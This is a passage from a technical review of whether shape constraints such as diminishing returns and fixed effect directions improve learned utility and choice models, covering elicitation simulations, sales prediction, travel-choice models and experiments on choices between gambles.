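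Wei and colleagues also tried a poor set of starting amounts (0, 3, 3.5 and 4), which left almost all of the curve's rise between 0 and 3. Concavity helped more here, lowering errors throughout the first five rounds, because without it some badly shaped curves took longer to rule out. The constrained version's error was 1.47 after 4 questions, 0.36 after 18 and 0.14 after 34. The advantage again shrank as the unconstrained version learned the curve's shape from the answers. The published constraint leaves out the last stretch of the curve, so full concavity might have saved a few more questions in both tests.

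This method would be fragile with real people, because one wrong answer eliminates the true curve for good. If a person chooses the favoured option 85% to 92% of the time, which matches the 75% to 85% consistency of real people, the chance of answering 15 questions without a mistake is about 9% to 28%. Real people therefore fall between the two simulations. In both, assuming concavity speeds up learning when information is scarce, as the estimation rates for constrained curves would suggest, but neither gives a usable estimate of how many answers the assumption would save in practice.

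### An earlier test, without a person

In 2016, Jauch and Peña tested shape constraints in Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best setting of something when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The method fits a curve to the results so far, estimates how uncertain that curve is, and uses both to choose the next setting. They argued that constraints would suit utility functions elicited from people, but they didn't include any such functions in their experiments.

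The goal of one experiment was to find the best sample size for a study. Each extra participant reduces the expected error by less than the one before but adds a constant 0.0008 to the total loss, so the loss is roughly convex, falling steeply at first and later rising slowly. Across 50 random starting points, the model with a convexity constraint found lower losses on average, and its results depended less on the starting point. However, these losses were each model's own estimates at the settings it had tried, so the advantage may come partly from the estimates themselves.

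The other experiment tuned two settings of a program that predicts ozone levels, using the weaker constraint that the error falls to a single low point and then rises. The constrained version settled sooner and with less uncertainty, but the comparison was run from one starting point, and a false assumption can also make a model more certain.

### When the assumption is false

Chen and Liu designed their simulated person to have diminishing returns, and so did Wei and colleagues. If the questions are the same and the answers are error-free, adding a true constraint cannot increase the worst-case error, because it rules out only wrong curves. The simulations could therefore measure how much a correct assumption helps, but they could not show harm. Both studies also used the same family of exponential curves, so they provide little evidence about people whose returns diminish in some other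 pattern.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, simulated a person for whom concavity is false. Outcomes ran from −0.5 to 0.5, which could stand for losing or gaining up to half of an investment, and the utility function was

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{2}{8}(e^{8x}-1) & \text{if } x\le 0\\[2pt] \tfrac13(1-e^{-3x}) & \text{if } x>0\end{cases}$$

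The simulated person's utility curve is convex for losses, concave for gains, and twice as steep just below zero as just above it, much like the value function in prospect theory. The learner assumed only that a better outcome never has lower utility. It offered the person choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, selecting each choice to split the remaining curves. The person's answers contained no errors.

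| Questions | Largest error of the best estimate | Widest remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

Both measures use a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The estimate became fairly accurate after 50 questions, but the uncertainty shrank slowly. After ten questions, the utility of at least one outcome could still have been almost anything from 0 to 1.

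Zhang and colleagues did not run a concave learner on this person, but simple arithmetic gives the minimum error it would make at a loss of 0.17. The true utility there is about 0.12 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A concave curve with the correct end points cannot lie below the straight line between them, which is at 0.33 at that point. A concave learner must therefore be wrong by at least 0.21, and, as in the worked example with a threshold, asking more questions would not remove the error. The unconstrained learner's error was below 0.21 after ten questions and about a quarter of that after fifty, although Zhang and colleagues measured it only at the outcomes the learner was tracking.

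Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an older one that uses randomly chosen gambles, testing both on a simulated person with concave utility. After 50 questions, the older method had narrowed the possible utility curves well if it was given either the curve's shape or its maximum slope. The new method also narrowed them without being given either, which suggests that well-chosen questions can partly replace knowledge of the shape.

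They then used the learned utilities to choose investments and tested the choices on past returns from ten financial indices. The simulated investor had the utility function above, and each method was limited to 30 questions. The new method, given no information about shape, produced steadier results across levels of caution than the older method did even when the older method was given the correct S shape. But they judged the investments by accumulated wealth. Someone who dislikes losses this much might prefer a portfolio that ends with less money, so the test does not establish which method served the investor better.

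A false constraint can be easy to detect when answers contain no errors. This person prefers an even chance of losing 0.5 or nothing to a certain loss of 0.25, because the gamble has an average utility of 0.24 and the certain loss only 0.06. No concave curve fits that choice, so a learner that eliminates curves would have none left, and the designer would know something was wrong. When answers are noisy, the designer gets no such warning. A learner like Chen and Liu's, which estimates the error scale together with the curve, can treat the choice as a mistake and raise its estimate of the noise. It could then model someone who consistently gambles to avoid losses as a cautious person who often answers carelessly.

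## Tests on ratings, sales and travel choices

Researchers don't know the true utility function of a real shopper or traveller, so tests on field data mostly measure how well a model predicts. A constrained model can predict better than an unconstrained one because its designer fixed the direction of an effect, for example by requiring that a higher fare never makes a bus more attractive, or because the designer required the effect to level off. Only the second constraint involves diminishing returns. Most studies constrain direction alone. Where researchers have tested the levelling-off constraint separately, it has changed the error by a few per cent, sometimes increasing it.

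### Five datasets of sales and ratings

Gupta and colleagues tested their constraints on five prediction problems. They predicted monthly car sales from price, and six-month sales of wooden jigsaw puzzles from Amazon reviews. The other three problems were to predict human judgements, namely the share of people who considered a web domain name "premium", the points a magazine gave to wines, and how well people thought a search result matched a query. None of the five problems involved predicting one person's choices, and some inputs, such as a wine's price, are clues to quality rather than things people want.

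The table gives the mean squared error on the test examples. The additive models have one curve per input, and the lattice models also allow interactions between inputs.

| Task | Inputs | Training / test examples | Model | No shape constraint | Direction only | Curvature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 1 | 109 / 32 | Network | 10,931 | – | 10,590 |
| | | | Additive | – | 10,727 | 10,593 |
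| Puzzle sales | 3 | 156 / 200 | Network | 5,652 | – | 6,927 |
| | | | Additive | – | 8,270 | 8,189 |
| | | | Lattice | – | 8,838 | 8,315 |
| Domain names (curvature without direction) | 18 | 1,522 / 217 | Network | 2.00 | – | 0.00219 |
| | | | Additive | 0.1150 | – | 0.1120 |
| | | | Lattice | 0.1109 | – | 0.1078 |
| Wine ratings | 61 | 84,642 / 24,185 | Network | 4.79 | – | 6.21 |
| | | | Additive | – | 5.10 | 5.10 |
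| | | | Lattice | – | 4.85 | 4.83 |
| Query matching, a tenth of the data | 15 | about 128,000 / 366,440 | Network | 0.668 | – | 0.680 |
| | | | Additive | 0.756 | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| | | | Lattice | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| Query matching, full data | 15 | 1,282,532 / 366,440 | Network | 0.656 | – | 0.667 |
| | | | Additive | 0.743 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| | | | Lattice | 0.639 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

For wine ratings, a constraint requiring diminishing returns to price lowered the error from 4.85 to 4.83 in a lattice model whose predictions already rose with price. The typical miss stayed at about 2.2 points on a scale from 80 to 100. Gupta and colleagues found that the learned curves had the right shape with or without the constraint, so adding it made little difference.

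The query-matching test separates the effects of direction and curvature most clearly. In the additive model with a tenth of the data, fixing the direction of 14 inputs lowered the error from 0.756 to 0.710. Adding concavity in the most important input, relatedness, lowered it further to 0.702. Direction accounted for about 85% of the improvement, but it applied to 14 inputs and concavity to only one. On the full data, fixing direction lowered the error from 0.743 to 0.701, but adding concavity raised it to 0.722, undoing half the gain.

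A slightly false assumption would produce this reversal, because its bias matters more once data are plentiful. The result also conflicts with the paper's summary that the curvature constraints either reduced the error or did not affect it when the test and training data came from the same source. But each figure in the table comes from a single final training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

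The lattice models were more accurate than the additive ones on this task, but the constraints did not improve them. On the full data, fixing the directions raised their error from 0.639 to 0.654, and adding concavity made no further difference. Even the version listed as unconstrained had increasing curves, which may be why further constraints brought little benefit. Gupta and colleagues suspect that obeying the constraints in regions with hardly any data kept the lattice from fitting regions with plenty of data as closely as it could.

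The most dramatic figures in the table, 2.00 and 0.00219 for domain names, mean very little. When Gupta and colleagues trained each network 100 more times with the same settings, the unconstrained network's error was as high as 2.00 in only 6 runs, and the constrained network's was as low as 0.00219 in only 5. The table therefore compares one of the unconstrained network's worst runs with one of the constrained network's best. The additive and lattice models give a more believable estimate, with an improvement of nearly 3% from requiring concavity in the length of the name.

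The car dataset is too small to support firm conclusions. Every model's error on the 32 test examples was more than four times its error on the 14 examples used to choose settings, so a few unusual cars probably account for most of the test error.

### Puzzle sales and new cases

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the constraints helped most on the puzzle sales data, where the test examples came from a different period than the training examples. Business experts expected better star ratings to raise sales, each additional review to add less to sales than the last, and the hundredth word of a review to matter less than the tenth.

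The conclusion holds within each family of models. Adding curvature lowered the lattice model's error by 6% and the additive model's by 1%. The constrained network's error fell more, from 7,931 to 6,927, but both versions of the network were concave. The improvement came from also requiring sales to rise with the number of reviews.

Although the constraints improved some models, the ordinary network, which had no shape constraint, forecast the later period most accurately. Its error was 5,652, 18% below that of the best constrained model.

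The puzzle data also cannot show that distribution shift made the constraints useful. The dataset was the second-smallest of the five, with 156 training examples, and a constraint should help more when data are scarce, even without a shift. The learned curves fit this explanation. Most of the training puzzles had between 1 and 15 reviews, and in that range the lattice model learned much the same curve with or without the concavity constraint. The constraint mattered mainly for puzzles with more reviews, which were rare in the training data.

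### Small gains and predictable behaviour

One conference reviewer of Gupta and colleagues' paper called the improvement in performance "minor or negligible" and saw less evidence of a benefit as the number of inputs grew. Another pointed out that unconstrained networks were often the best model on about half the tasks.

The pattern the first reviewer noticed may have more to do with the amount of training data than with the number of inputs, since the tasks with more inputs mostly had more training examples too. Query matching is a partial check because it always has 15 inputs while the amount of data changes. There, concavity helped the additive model with a tenth of the data and hurt it with all of it, which suggests that the amount of data matters at least as much as the number of inputs.

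The other reviewer disputed the claim that shape constraints need no tuning, because the designer still has to choose between convex and concave, and between increasing and decreasing. In the query-matching test, for example, Gupta and colleagues chose concavity for relatedness after an unconstrained model had learned a curve that looked like noisy diminishing returns. A designer who takes an assumption from the data isn't adding independent knowledge.

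Gupta and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy because queries in actual use differ from those in the training data. They prefer a model that behaves sensibly for every possible input to one that does slightly better on average but occasionally makes an embarrassing error. They also report that constrained models are easier to debug. The first reviewer agreed that constraints give designers more control, but doubted that they make complicated models easier to understand and asked for a user study to support the claim.

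It is easier to measure how much a model's error changes when it is retrained. On a tenth of the query data, the standard deviation of the error across retrainings was 1.69 for the ordinary network, 0.047 and 0.084 for the two constrained networks, and 0.002 for the lattice models. However, some of this stability must come from the design of the lattices, and the constrained networks differed from the ordinary one in other ways besides their constraints.

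### Which items shoppers return to

Nishimura, Sukegawa and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Online Item-choice Behavior*, studied a much larger set of individual choices. They used 28.3 million user-item pairs to predict which items visitors to the Chinese shopping site Tmall would look at again.

Their model gives the probability that a user will return to an item for every possible viewing history. If it counts up to three views in each of seven periods, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, histories. The unconstrained version uses the share of users with each history who returned. The constrained version requires that an extra view never lower the probability, and that recent views count for at least as much as older ones.

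Nishimura and colleagues had each model pick three items per user and scored the picks with F1, which combines the share of picks that were right with the share of returns that the model predicted. The constraints raised the score from 13.23% to 13.52% in this setting, and by 0.15 to 0.35 percentage points across all seven settings tried. These gains were small, even though the unconstrained version could not share information between similar histories.

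The constraint helped more when there was less training data. On random samples of the data, the unconstrained version quickly got worse, while the constrained one continued to perform well. With a tenth of the data, the unconstrained version assigned zero probability to a whole group of histories with three or more recent views, which makes no sense for people who keep looking at an item. The constraint removed these zeros by using data from histories with fewer views.

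Nishimura and colleagues also tried a stronger and a weaker assumption about recency. The stronger one requires that a shopper whose only views of an item were one yesterday and two the day before be at least as likely to return as a shopper who viewed it once on each of the last three days. The weaker one does not require this, since steady interest over three days might be the better sign. The two versions scored almost the same on the full data, but the stronger one did slightly better on samples of 10% and 1%. A debatable assumption can therefore be worth making when data are scarce. Both versions constrain only the direction of an effect, so they would allow the third view to add more than the first.

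### Flexible models of travel that get prices wrong

Transport researchers have tested constraints on choice data more than anyone else. Their standard model, the multinomial logit, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options and usually makes utility a linear function of cost and travel time. It yields a value of time, which is the utility lost per extra hour divided by the utility lost per extra unit of money. A negative value of time implies that a traveller would pay to make the journey longer.

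More flexible models usually predict better but can get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Theory-based residual neural networks*, Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020) trained a network on a survey in Singapore about walking, buses, ridesharing, driving and self-driving cars. As the bus fare increased, the utility the network assigned to taking the bus at first went up.

Averages can hide errors in the estimates for individual people. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), an unconstrained neural network implied that many people preferred longer travel times. Yet its median effect of travel time on utility was −0.02, almost the same as the logit model's −0.022.

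More powerful models have not removed the problem. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN and Mitra, two networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. One dataset came from a survey in which people chose between wearable devices. Raising a device's price lowered its predicted chance of being chosen in only 40.8% of test cases with TabPFN and 45.6% with Mitra. When the price of the first device rose by 10%, TabPFN predicted that its market share would rise by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit predicted a fall of 4.8 points.

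For trips in London, Mitra predicted that a 10% increase in the cost of driving would raise the share of trips made by car by about one percentage point. A plausible reason is that expensive car journeys tend to be long, and people are more likely to drive long distances. A model that relies on this pattern can predict ordinary trips well but still be useless for setting a road charge.

### What it costs to fix the direction

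In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023), Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo generated pairs of artificial travellers who differed only in the cost or travel time of one option. They penalised the network whenever it predicted that a higher cost or longer travel time would make that option more likely to be chosen. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024) suggests that penalising slopes in the wrong direction may work better than penalising steep slopes in general.

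In *RUMBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2024) built utility curves from many small decision trees and rejected any split that would make a curve slope in the wrong direction. Wang, Mo and Zhao took a weighted average of the utilities from a logit and a neural network, which makes sensible answers more likely but does not guarantee them. Wang, Sun and colleagues fitted a logit in which higher costs must lower utility, then added a correction based on the pretrained model's predictions. They held that correction fixed when predicting the effect of a price change, so the predicted effect has the right sign.

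The table compares accuracy on test data. For the London trips with boosted trees, it gives the log loss instead, where lower is better.

| Method and data | Straight-line logit | Flexible, unconstrained | Flexible, with direction built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit blended with a network; 8,418 Singapore survey answers | 50.6% | 55.8% | 57.0% (no guarantee) |
| Penalty on an ordinary network; 7,778 Swiss survey answers | 66.1% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
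| Penalty on separate networks for each option; same data | 66.1% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Boosted trees; over 80,000 London trips | 0.709 | 0.654 | 0.674 |
| Corrected logit; 10,719 Swiss survey answers | 64.8% | 69.8% (Mitra), 72.5% (TabPFN) | 70.5%, 71.6% |
| Corrected logit; 81,086 London trips | 71.7% | 73.8% (Mitra) | 73.2% |
| Corrected logit; 6,362 choices of wearable device | 62.8% | 67.1% (Mitra), 67.0% (TabPFN) | 66.1%, 66.4% |

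Building in the direction usually lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, and every constrained model in the table still beat the logit. The blended model was more accurate than the network alone, but Wang, Mo and Zhao chose the weights by looking at the test data, which inflates the blend's measured accuracy. Their network was also a weak baseline. Its log loss was 2.86, compared with 1.61 for giving all five options equal probability, so it often gave a high probability to the wrong option. The same kind of blend also beat both of its parts on choices between gambles (89.2%, against 88.3% for the network and 69.2% for the theory) and on choices between earlier and later payments (77.6%, against 71.2% and 56.7%).

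Constraining boosted trees also reduces accuracy only slightly. The typical probability assigned to the mode of travel people actually chose was about 49% for the logit, 51% for the constrained trees and 52% for the unconstrained trees. The gap between the two tree models is not due only to fixing the directions of effects, because Salvadé and Hillel also barred inputs from interacting in the constrained model. When they let personal characteristics interact freely, kept the directions fixed for trip characteristics and tuned the model more, the typical probability rose to about 51.5% (a cross-entropy loss of 0.663), closing more than half of the gap.

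A crude constraint can make predictions less accurate. Wang, Sun and colleagues also tried a network with non-negative weights, which guarantee that cost affects choices in the right direction. It predicted 52.6% of the London trips correctly, compared with 70.8% for the logit on the same test set. If the network used ReLU units throughout, as their description suggests, it also forced the curve to be convex, so the result is little evidence about the effect of constraining direction alone.

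### New travellers and true values

The Swiss survey can be used to test a mild distribution shift. Each respondent answered nine questions about travelling by train, by car or on a proposed new line called Swissmetro. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that Mitra was 14.1 points more accurate than the logit when the training and test data included answers from the same respondents, but only 5.0 points more accurate when the test respondents were new. Mitra led the corrected logit by 1.5 points with the same respondents and trailed it by 0.7 with new ones, though the 0.7-point difference is within the margin of error. Fixing the direction seems to reduce accuracy less with new people, but these data do not show that it improves accuracy.

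Planners care more about market shares than about individual choices. Haj Yahia and colleagues report that constraints made both of their networks better at predicting shares on test data. But their published error figures do not match the shares they list. Recalculating from those shares shows that constraints reduced the typical error from 1.2 to 1.0 percentage points for the ordinary network but raised it from 1.4 to 1.9 for the other.

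The constraints removed nearly all the absurd values of time. In the ordinary network, 25% to 31% of the values were negative, depending on the mode of travel, but at most 0.1% were negative with the penalty. In the network with a separate part for each option, the share fell from 4–6% to at most 1.5%.

An estimated effect can have the right sign but an implausible size. In that second design, the constrained model's estimates of the value of an hour's car travel averaged 2,747 Swiss francs, with a median of 107. Estimated effects can also be too small. When Wang, Sun and colleagues fitted the logit and the pretrained model's contribution together instead of in turn, accuracy rose slightly, but with TabPFN on the Swiss data the effect of cost shrank to zero in 9 of 10 runs. A model with no cost effect never predicts that demand will rise with price, so it passes the test of direction without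 having learned anything about how people respond to prices.

Kim and Bansal (2024), in *A new flexible and partially monotonic discrete choice model*, used simulated travellers to test a lattice model that fixes whether selected inputs make an option more or less appealing. An unconstrained network predicted choices marginally better, but the lattice model was much better at recovering what the simulated travellers would pay for improvements, both individually and on average. Of the travel studies, this is the clearest evidence that a constraint can help recover preferences while slightly hurting prediction, though the constraint was on the direction of effects, not on diminishing returns.

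*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) compared a logit model, an ordinary neural network and a model combining the two on real choices. It reports that they differed less in accuracy than in what they showed about people's choices. The ordinary network allowed utility to rise with longer journeys and higher fares.

### Curvature in travel times and costs

RUMBoost constrained only the direction of effects, so the shapes of its curves were learned from the data. For walking and driving, the curves showed diminishing returns, with each extra minute of travel lowering utility by less than the one before. For buses, the effect of each extra minute was roughly constant, and for trains it grew. Utility for cycling fell at first, levelled off between half an hour and an hour, and then dropped quickly. As cost rose, utility for both driving and public transport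 fell sharply, flattened, and fell again at around two pounds.

Assuming diminishing returns for every mode of travel would therefore have been correct for walking and driving but wrong for trains and long bicycle rides. When Salvadé and Hillel refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, the curves kept similar shapes. The curves for cycling and trains varied most in scale, partly because few people cycled and many public transport trips involved no train. The findings for those two modes are less certain than those for walking and driving, but they are still a reason not to assume the same curvature for every mode.

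In a later paper, *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, the same researchers also let the designer constrain curvature (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026). They applied boosted curves to nine kinds of choice model and two travel datasets. The boosted versions had a lower test loss than models with straight-line utilities in 35 of 36 comparisons.

This is strong evidence against straight lines, but it is not evidence that a curvature constraint helps. Straight lines also satisfy such a constraint, so the comparison only measures the benefit of letting a curve bend. The researchers also found that smoother curves consistently overfitted less than curves with jumps, but smoothness is a separate assumption from diminishing returns.

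*ParamBoost* (2026), which introduced these boosted curves, comes closer to testing the constraint itself. Across several real-world datasets, its unconstrained version consistently predicted better than leading additive models of other kinds. Designers could constrain direction, curvature or smoothness where they wanted, with a modest loss in accuracy.

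## Experiments on how people choose between gambles

Choices between gambles can reveal the curvature of a utility function, which ordinary purchases cannot, so they should be a good test of whether assuming diminishing returns helps. The largest direct comparisons between predicting with theory and predicting from data alone also use these choices. Theory improved predictions most when data were scarce or the gambles were unfamiliar. But the theories contain much more than diminishing returns, and in the one study that varied their components separately, diminishing returns contributed little.

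### What the models have to predict

A participant might choose between $16 for certain and a 40% chance of $50. The model receives the prizes and probabilities and predicts what share of participants will take the gamble. Researchers usually score it by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points, because 0.1² is 0.01.

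The error cannot reach zero because the actual shares come from a limited number of people. In the largest dataset, about 16 people answered each problem, five times each. For a problem that divides people evenly, chance alone adds between 0.003 and 0.016 to the error, depending on how consistently each person gives the same answer.

Most theories of these choices give each gamble a value with a formula like

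$$V=\sum_i w(p_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ are the possible payoffs and $p_i$ their probabilities. Diminishing returns are an assumption about $u$, the utility of money. The function $w$ represents probability weighting, the tendency to treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. If $u$ is a straight line and $w$ leaves probabilities unchanged, $V$ is simply the average payoff. A theory can improve predictions through either function, or through something the formula leaves out, such as fear of regret.

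### Training on a theory first

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to imitate a psychological theory before training them on real choices. The theory, called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people compare the average payoffs of the two gambles and then adjust for outcomes they imagine. It treats this imagination as biased, in that people tend to expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoid gambles they would probably regret immediately.

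The researchers pretrained the network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems. They then trained it on human choices, adjusting it in very small steps so that it would keep what it had learned from BEAST.

Pretraining helped a lot when there was little data. In a 2015 prediction contest with at most 90 problems to learn from, standard machine-learning methods that used only the description of the gambles had mean squared errors of 0.055 to 0.074. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and the pretrained network had an error of 0.0053. The network's predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 23 to 27 for the standard methods.

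To see whether the benefit would last with more data, Bourgin and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to answer 13,006 problems. They then trained networks, some pretrained and some not, on increasing shares of the resulting dataset, choices13k.

| Share of the training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in error from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
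| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 400 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, pretraining lowered the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all of it, the two networks had almost identical errors, 0.00947 and 0.00945. The theory still saved data and training time. With 4% of the problems, the pretrained network was already slightly more accurate than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all of them. Saving data matters because most experiments are small. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, describe the scarcity of data as an important bottleneck.

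BEAST has no utility curve with diminishing returns, so this improvement cannot have come from one. It compares average payoffs, which count each dollar equally. One of its four biases treats all gains alike, whatever their size, but that is a jump at zero, not a gradual levelling-off. Pretraining may have helped mainly by teaching the network to multiply payoffs by probabilities, which almost any theory could have taught it. Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a simpler theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, would have worked as well.

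### From a utility curve to an unconstrained network

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compares increasingly flexible models on 9,831 of the online problems. The simplest ranks gambles by average payoff. The second learns a utility curve $u$ from the data, using a small neural network instead of a formula, and the third also learns the probability weighting $w$. The fourth can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way but still values each gamble separately. The last is an unconstrained network that takes in both gambles at once and predicts the choice.

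They trained each model on up to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Learned utility curve and probability weighting | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of two utility curves and two weightings | 84.15% |

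Adding probability weighting to the utility curve corrected about nine predictions in a thousand, and removing all constraints corrected another 25. The largest reduction in squared error came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. A utility function cannot represent that dependence, because it assigns each gamble a number without regard to the alternative.

The ranking depended on the amount of data. With fewer than 300 problems, as in earlier experiments, researchers' theories predicted better than the machine-learned ones, and BEAST predicted best. The learned utility curve needed about a quarter of the data, or about 2,300 problems, to outperform every utility formula researchers had proposed. The model that also learned probability weighting needed about a fifth to outperform the corresponding formulas. With still more data, the unconstrained network predicted better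 than BEAST.

Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, shows the same reversal. It applies probability weighting to outcomes in order of size, and it rules out preferring a gamble that is worse in every respect. It predicted better than a model with one weighting function and no such restriction when datasets were small, but slightly worse when they were large. Peterson and colleagues suggest that limited data may have kept psychological theories simple.

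The learned utility curve showed diminishing returns, with each additional dollar mattering less, although nothing required it to. It also treated gains and losses differently, as theorists had proposed. With this much data, requiring diminishing returns would have corrected little. The requirement might have helped with only a few hundred problems, but the comparison with fixed formulas cannot show this, because such formulas need little data whatever their shape. A test of the assumption itself would compare two learned curves, only one of which was required to show diminishing returns. The published accuracies also start with the learned curve, so they do not show how much it improved on predictions from average payoffs alone.

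The final model in the table adds back some theory. It has two utility curves, one weighing losses more heavily than gains, and two weighting functions, one exaggerating small probabilities. Neural networks set how much of each to use for a given pair of gambles. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of choices, learned from the data, will be mistakes. The model was almost as accurate as the unconstrained network at predicting the majority choice, and it needed less data. Structure was therefore useful even with a large dataset, but much of it described when people change how they evaluate gambles.

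### What the learned curve measures

A model can predict these choices well without recovering how much people value money. According to Bourgin and colleagues, participants received a tenth of one randomly selected result as a bonus, so a selected win of 50 dollars paid 5 dollars. If the selected result was negative, the bonus was zero, so losing 50 dollars cost participants no more than losing 5.

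Someone who cared only about the bonus would have a convex utility curve, flat for losses and rising in a straight line for gains. The rule gives such a person a reason to take risks whenever losses are possible, since a larger loss leaves the bonus unchanged. A model that learns from these choices could attribute the resulting risk-taking to people's feelings about losses.

The bonuses were also very small. Rabin showed in his argument about small gambles that a few dollars can hardly change the value of a dollar to someone with ordinary savings. So the diminishing returns in the learned curve more likely reflect how people react to the amounts on the screen than how money improves their lives. Such a curve may predict other choices in the same experiment, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to divide an inheritance.

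### Students in a laboratory and workers online

The results may also depend on who took part. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on either the online dataset or the 2015 contest data, then tested each model on both. The contest data came from 446 participants in laboratory experiments at two Israeli universities.

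| Model | Source of human training data | Error on laboratory test | Error on online test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Pretrained network | Laboratory | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| The same network with added noise | Laboratory, with the noise fitted to online data | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |
| Network without pretraining | Online | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |
| Pretrained network | Online | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |

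Every model did worse on the other dataset than on the one it was fitted to. A network trained on thousands of online problems predicted the laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST, which has only a few adjustable numbers. However, BEAST had an advantage in this comparison because its designers had fitted it to laboratory data.

Laboratory and online choices differed most clearly in problems with stochastic dominance, where one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and is more likely to do so for some amounts. For example, one gamble pays 12, 14 or 96 dollars with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and another pays 12, 90 or 96 dollars with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first dominates because it is more likely to pay at least 14 dollars, equally likely to pay at least 90, and more likely to pay 96. In the laboratory, people chose the dominant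 gamble 84% to 100% of the time in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

Diminishing returns cannot explain this difference. If people weigh probabilities correctly, every increasing utility function gives the dominating gamble a higher value, whether the function is concave or convex. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose less carefully. They adapted the network trained on laboratory data by assuming that some online participants guessed and the others chose like the students but with more noise. The best fit had 27.6% of participants guessing. For the rest, it multiplied the log-odds of each choice by 0.62, which in the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to making the errors about 1.6 times as large.

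Together, the two changes move every prediction towards an even split. If 95% of students would choose an option, the noise lowers the figure to 86%, and the guessing lowers it further to 76%. This simple correction closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the laboratory-trained network and networks trained on the online data.

The online networks therefore learned, in part, a pattern of inattention. This pattern helps predict the choices of similar participants, but a system acting on people's behalf should not treat inattentive guesses as preferences. Thomas and colleagues do not call the laboratory data the correct standard, because students also fail attention checks. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how many rounds of feedback participants received.

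Peterson and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. Their original article includes a partial defence, since they found similar results when new participants faced a second set of 1,000 problems. But those participants also came from an online platform, so the check could not reveal a difference between online and laboratory behaviour.

Pretraining on BEAST seemed to help more across datasets than within one. In the last two rows of the table, it lowered the error by 0.003 on the online test and by 0.0056 on the laboratory test. But BEAST had been fitted to laboratory data, so pretraining gave the network some indirect information about the students. The network without pretraining was also less accurate than the original version by Bourgin and colleagues, which may exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

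### Giving the theory to the model as an input

Pretraining sets only a network's starting weights, and enough data can erase its influence. Another approach is to give the machine-learning model a theory's prediction for each problem as an input. The model can then learn when to rely on the theory and when to depart from it.

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report the results of a 2018 contest with 210 training problems and 60 new ones for the test. Twenty teams submitted models. The winning model combined boosted decision trees with BEAST's predictions and with separate inputs for the tendencies that BEAST assumes. The organisers measured accuracy by the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did:

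- For the winner, the number was 23.7.
- For the runner-up, which was based on BEAST and used no machine learning, it was 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance.
- For the only entry without any psychological theory, it was 15.2. That entry finished 16th.

Prediction error depended on the choice of theory. Plonsky and colleagues tested several theories on 48 problems in which participants knew the probabilities and had not yet seen any results. A version of cumulative prospect theory with random errors had a mean squared error of 0.0198 on its own and 0.0190 as an input to a random forest. Prospect theory includes a value function with diminishing returns for both gains and losses. BEAST has no such curve, but its errors were about half as large, at 0.0100 on its own and 0.0092 as an input to the random forest.

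The comparison makes it hard to attribute the success of theory in these contests to diminishing returns. It does not prove that a utility curve is useless, because the theories differ in many other ways. BEAST's designers had also developed it for problems of this kind and fitted it to additional data.

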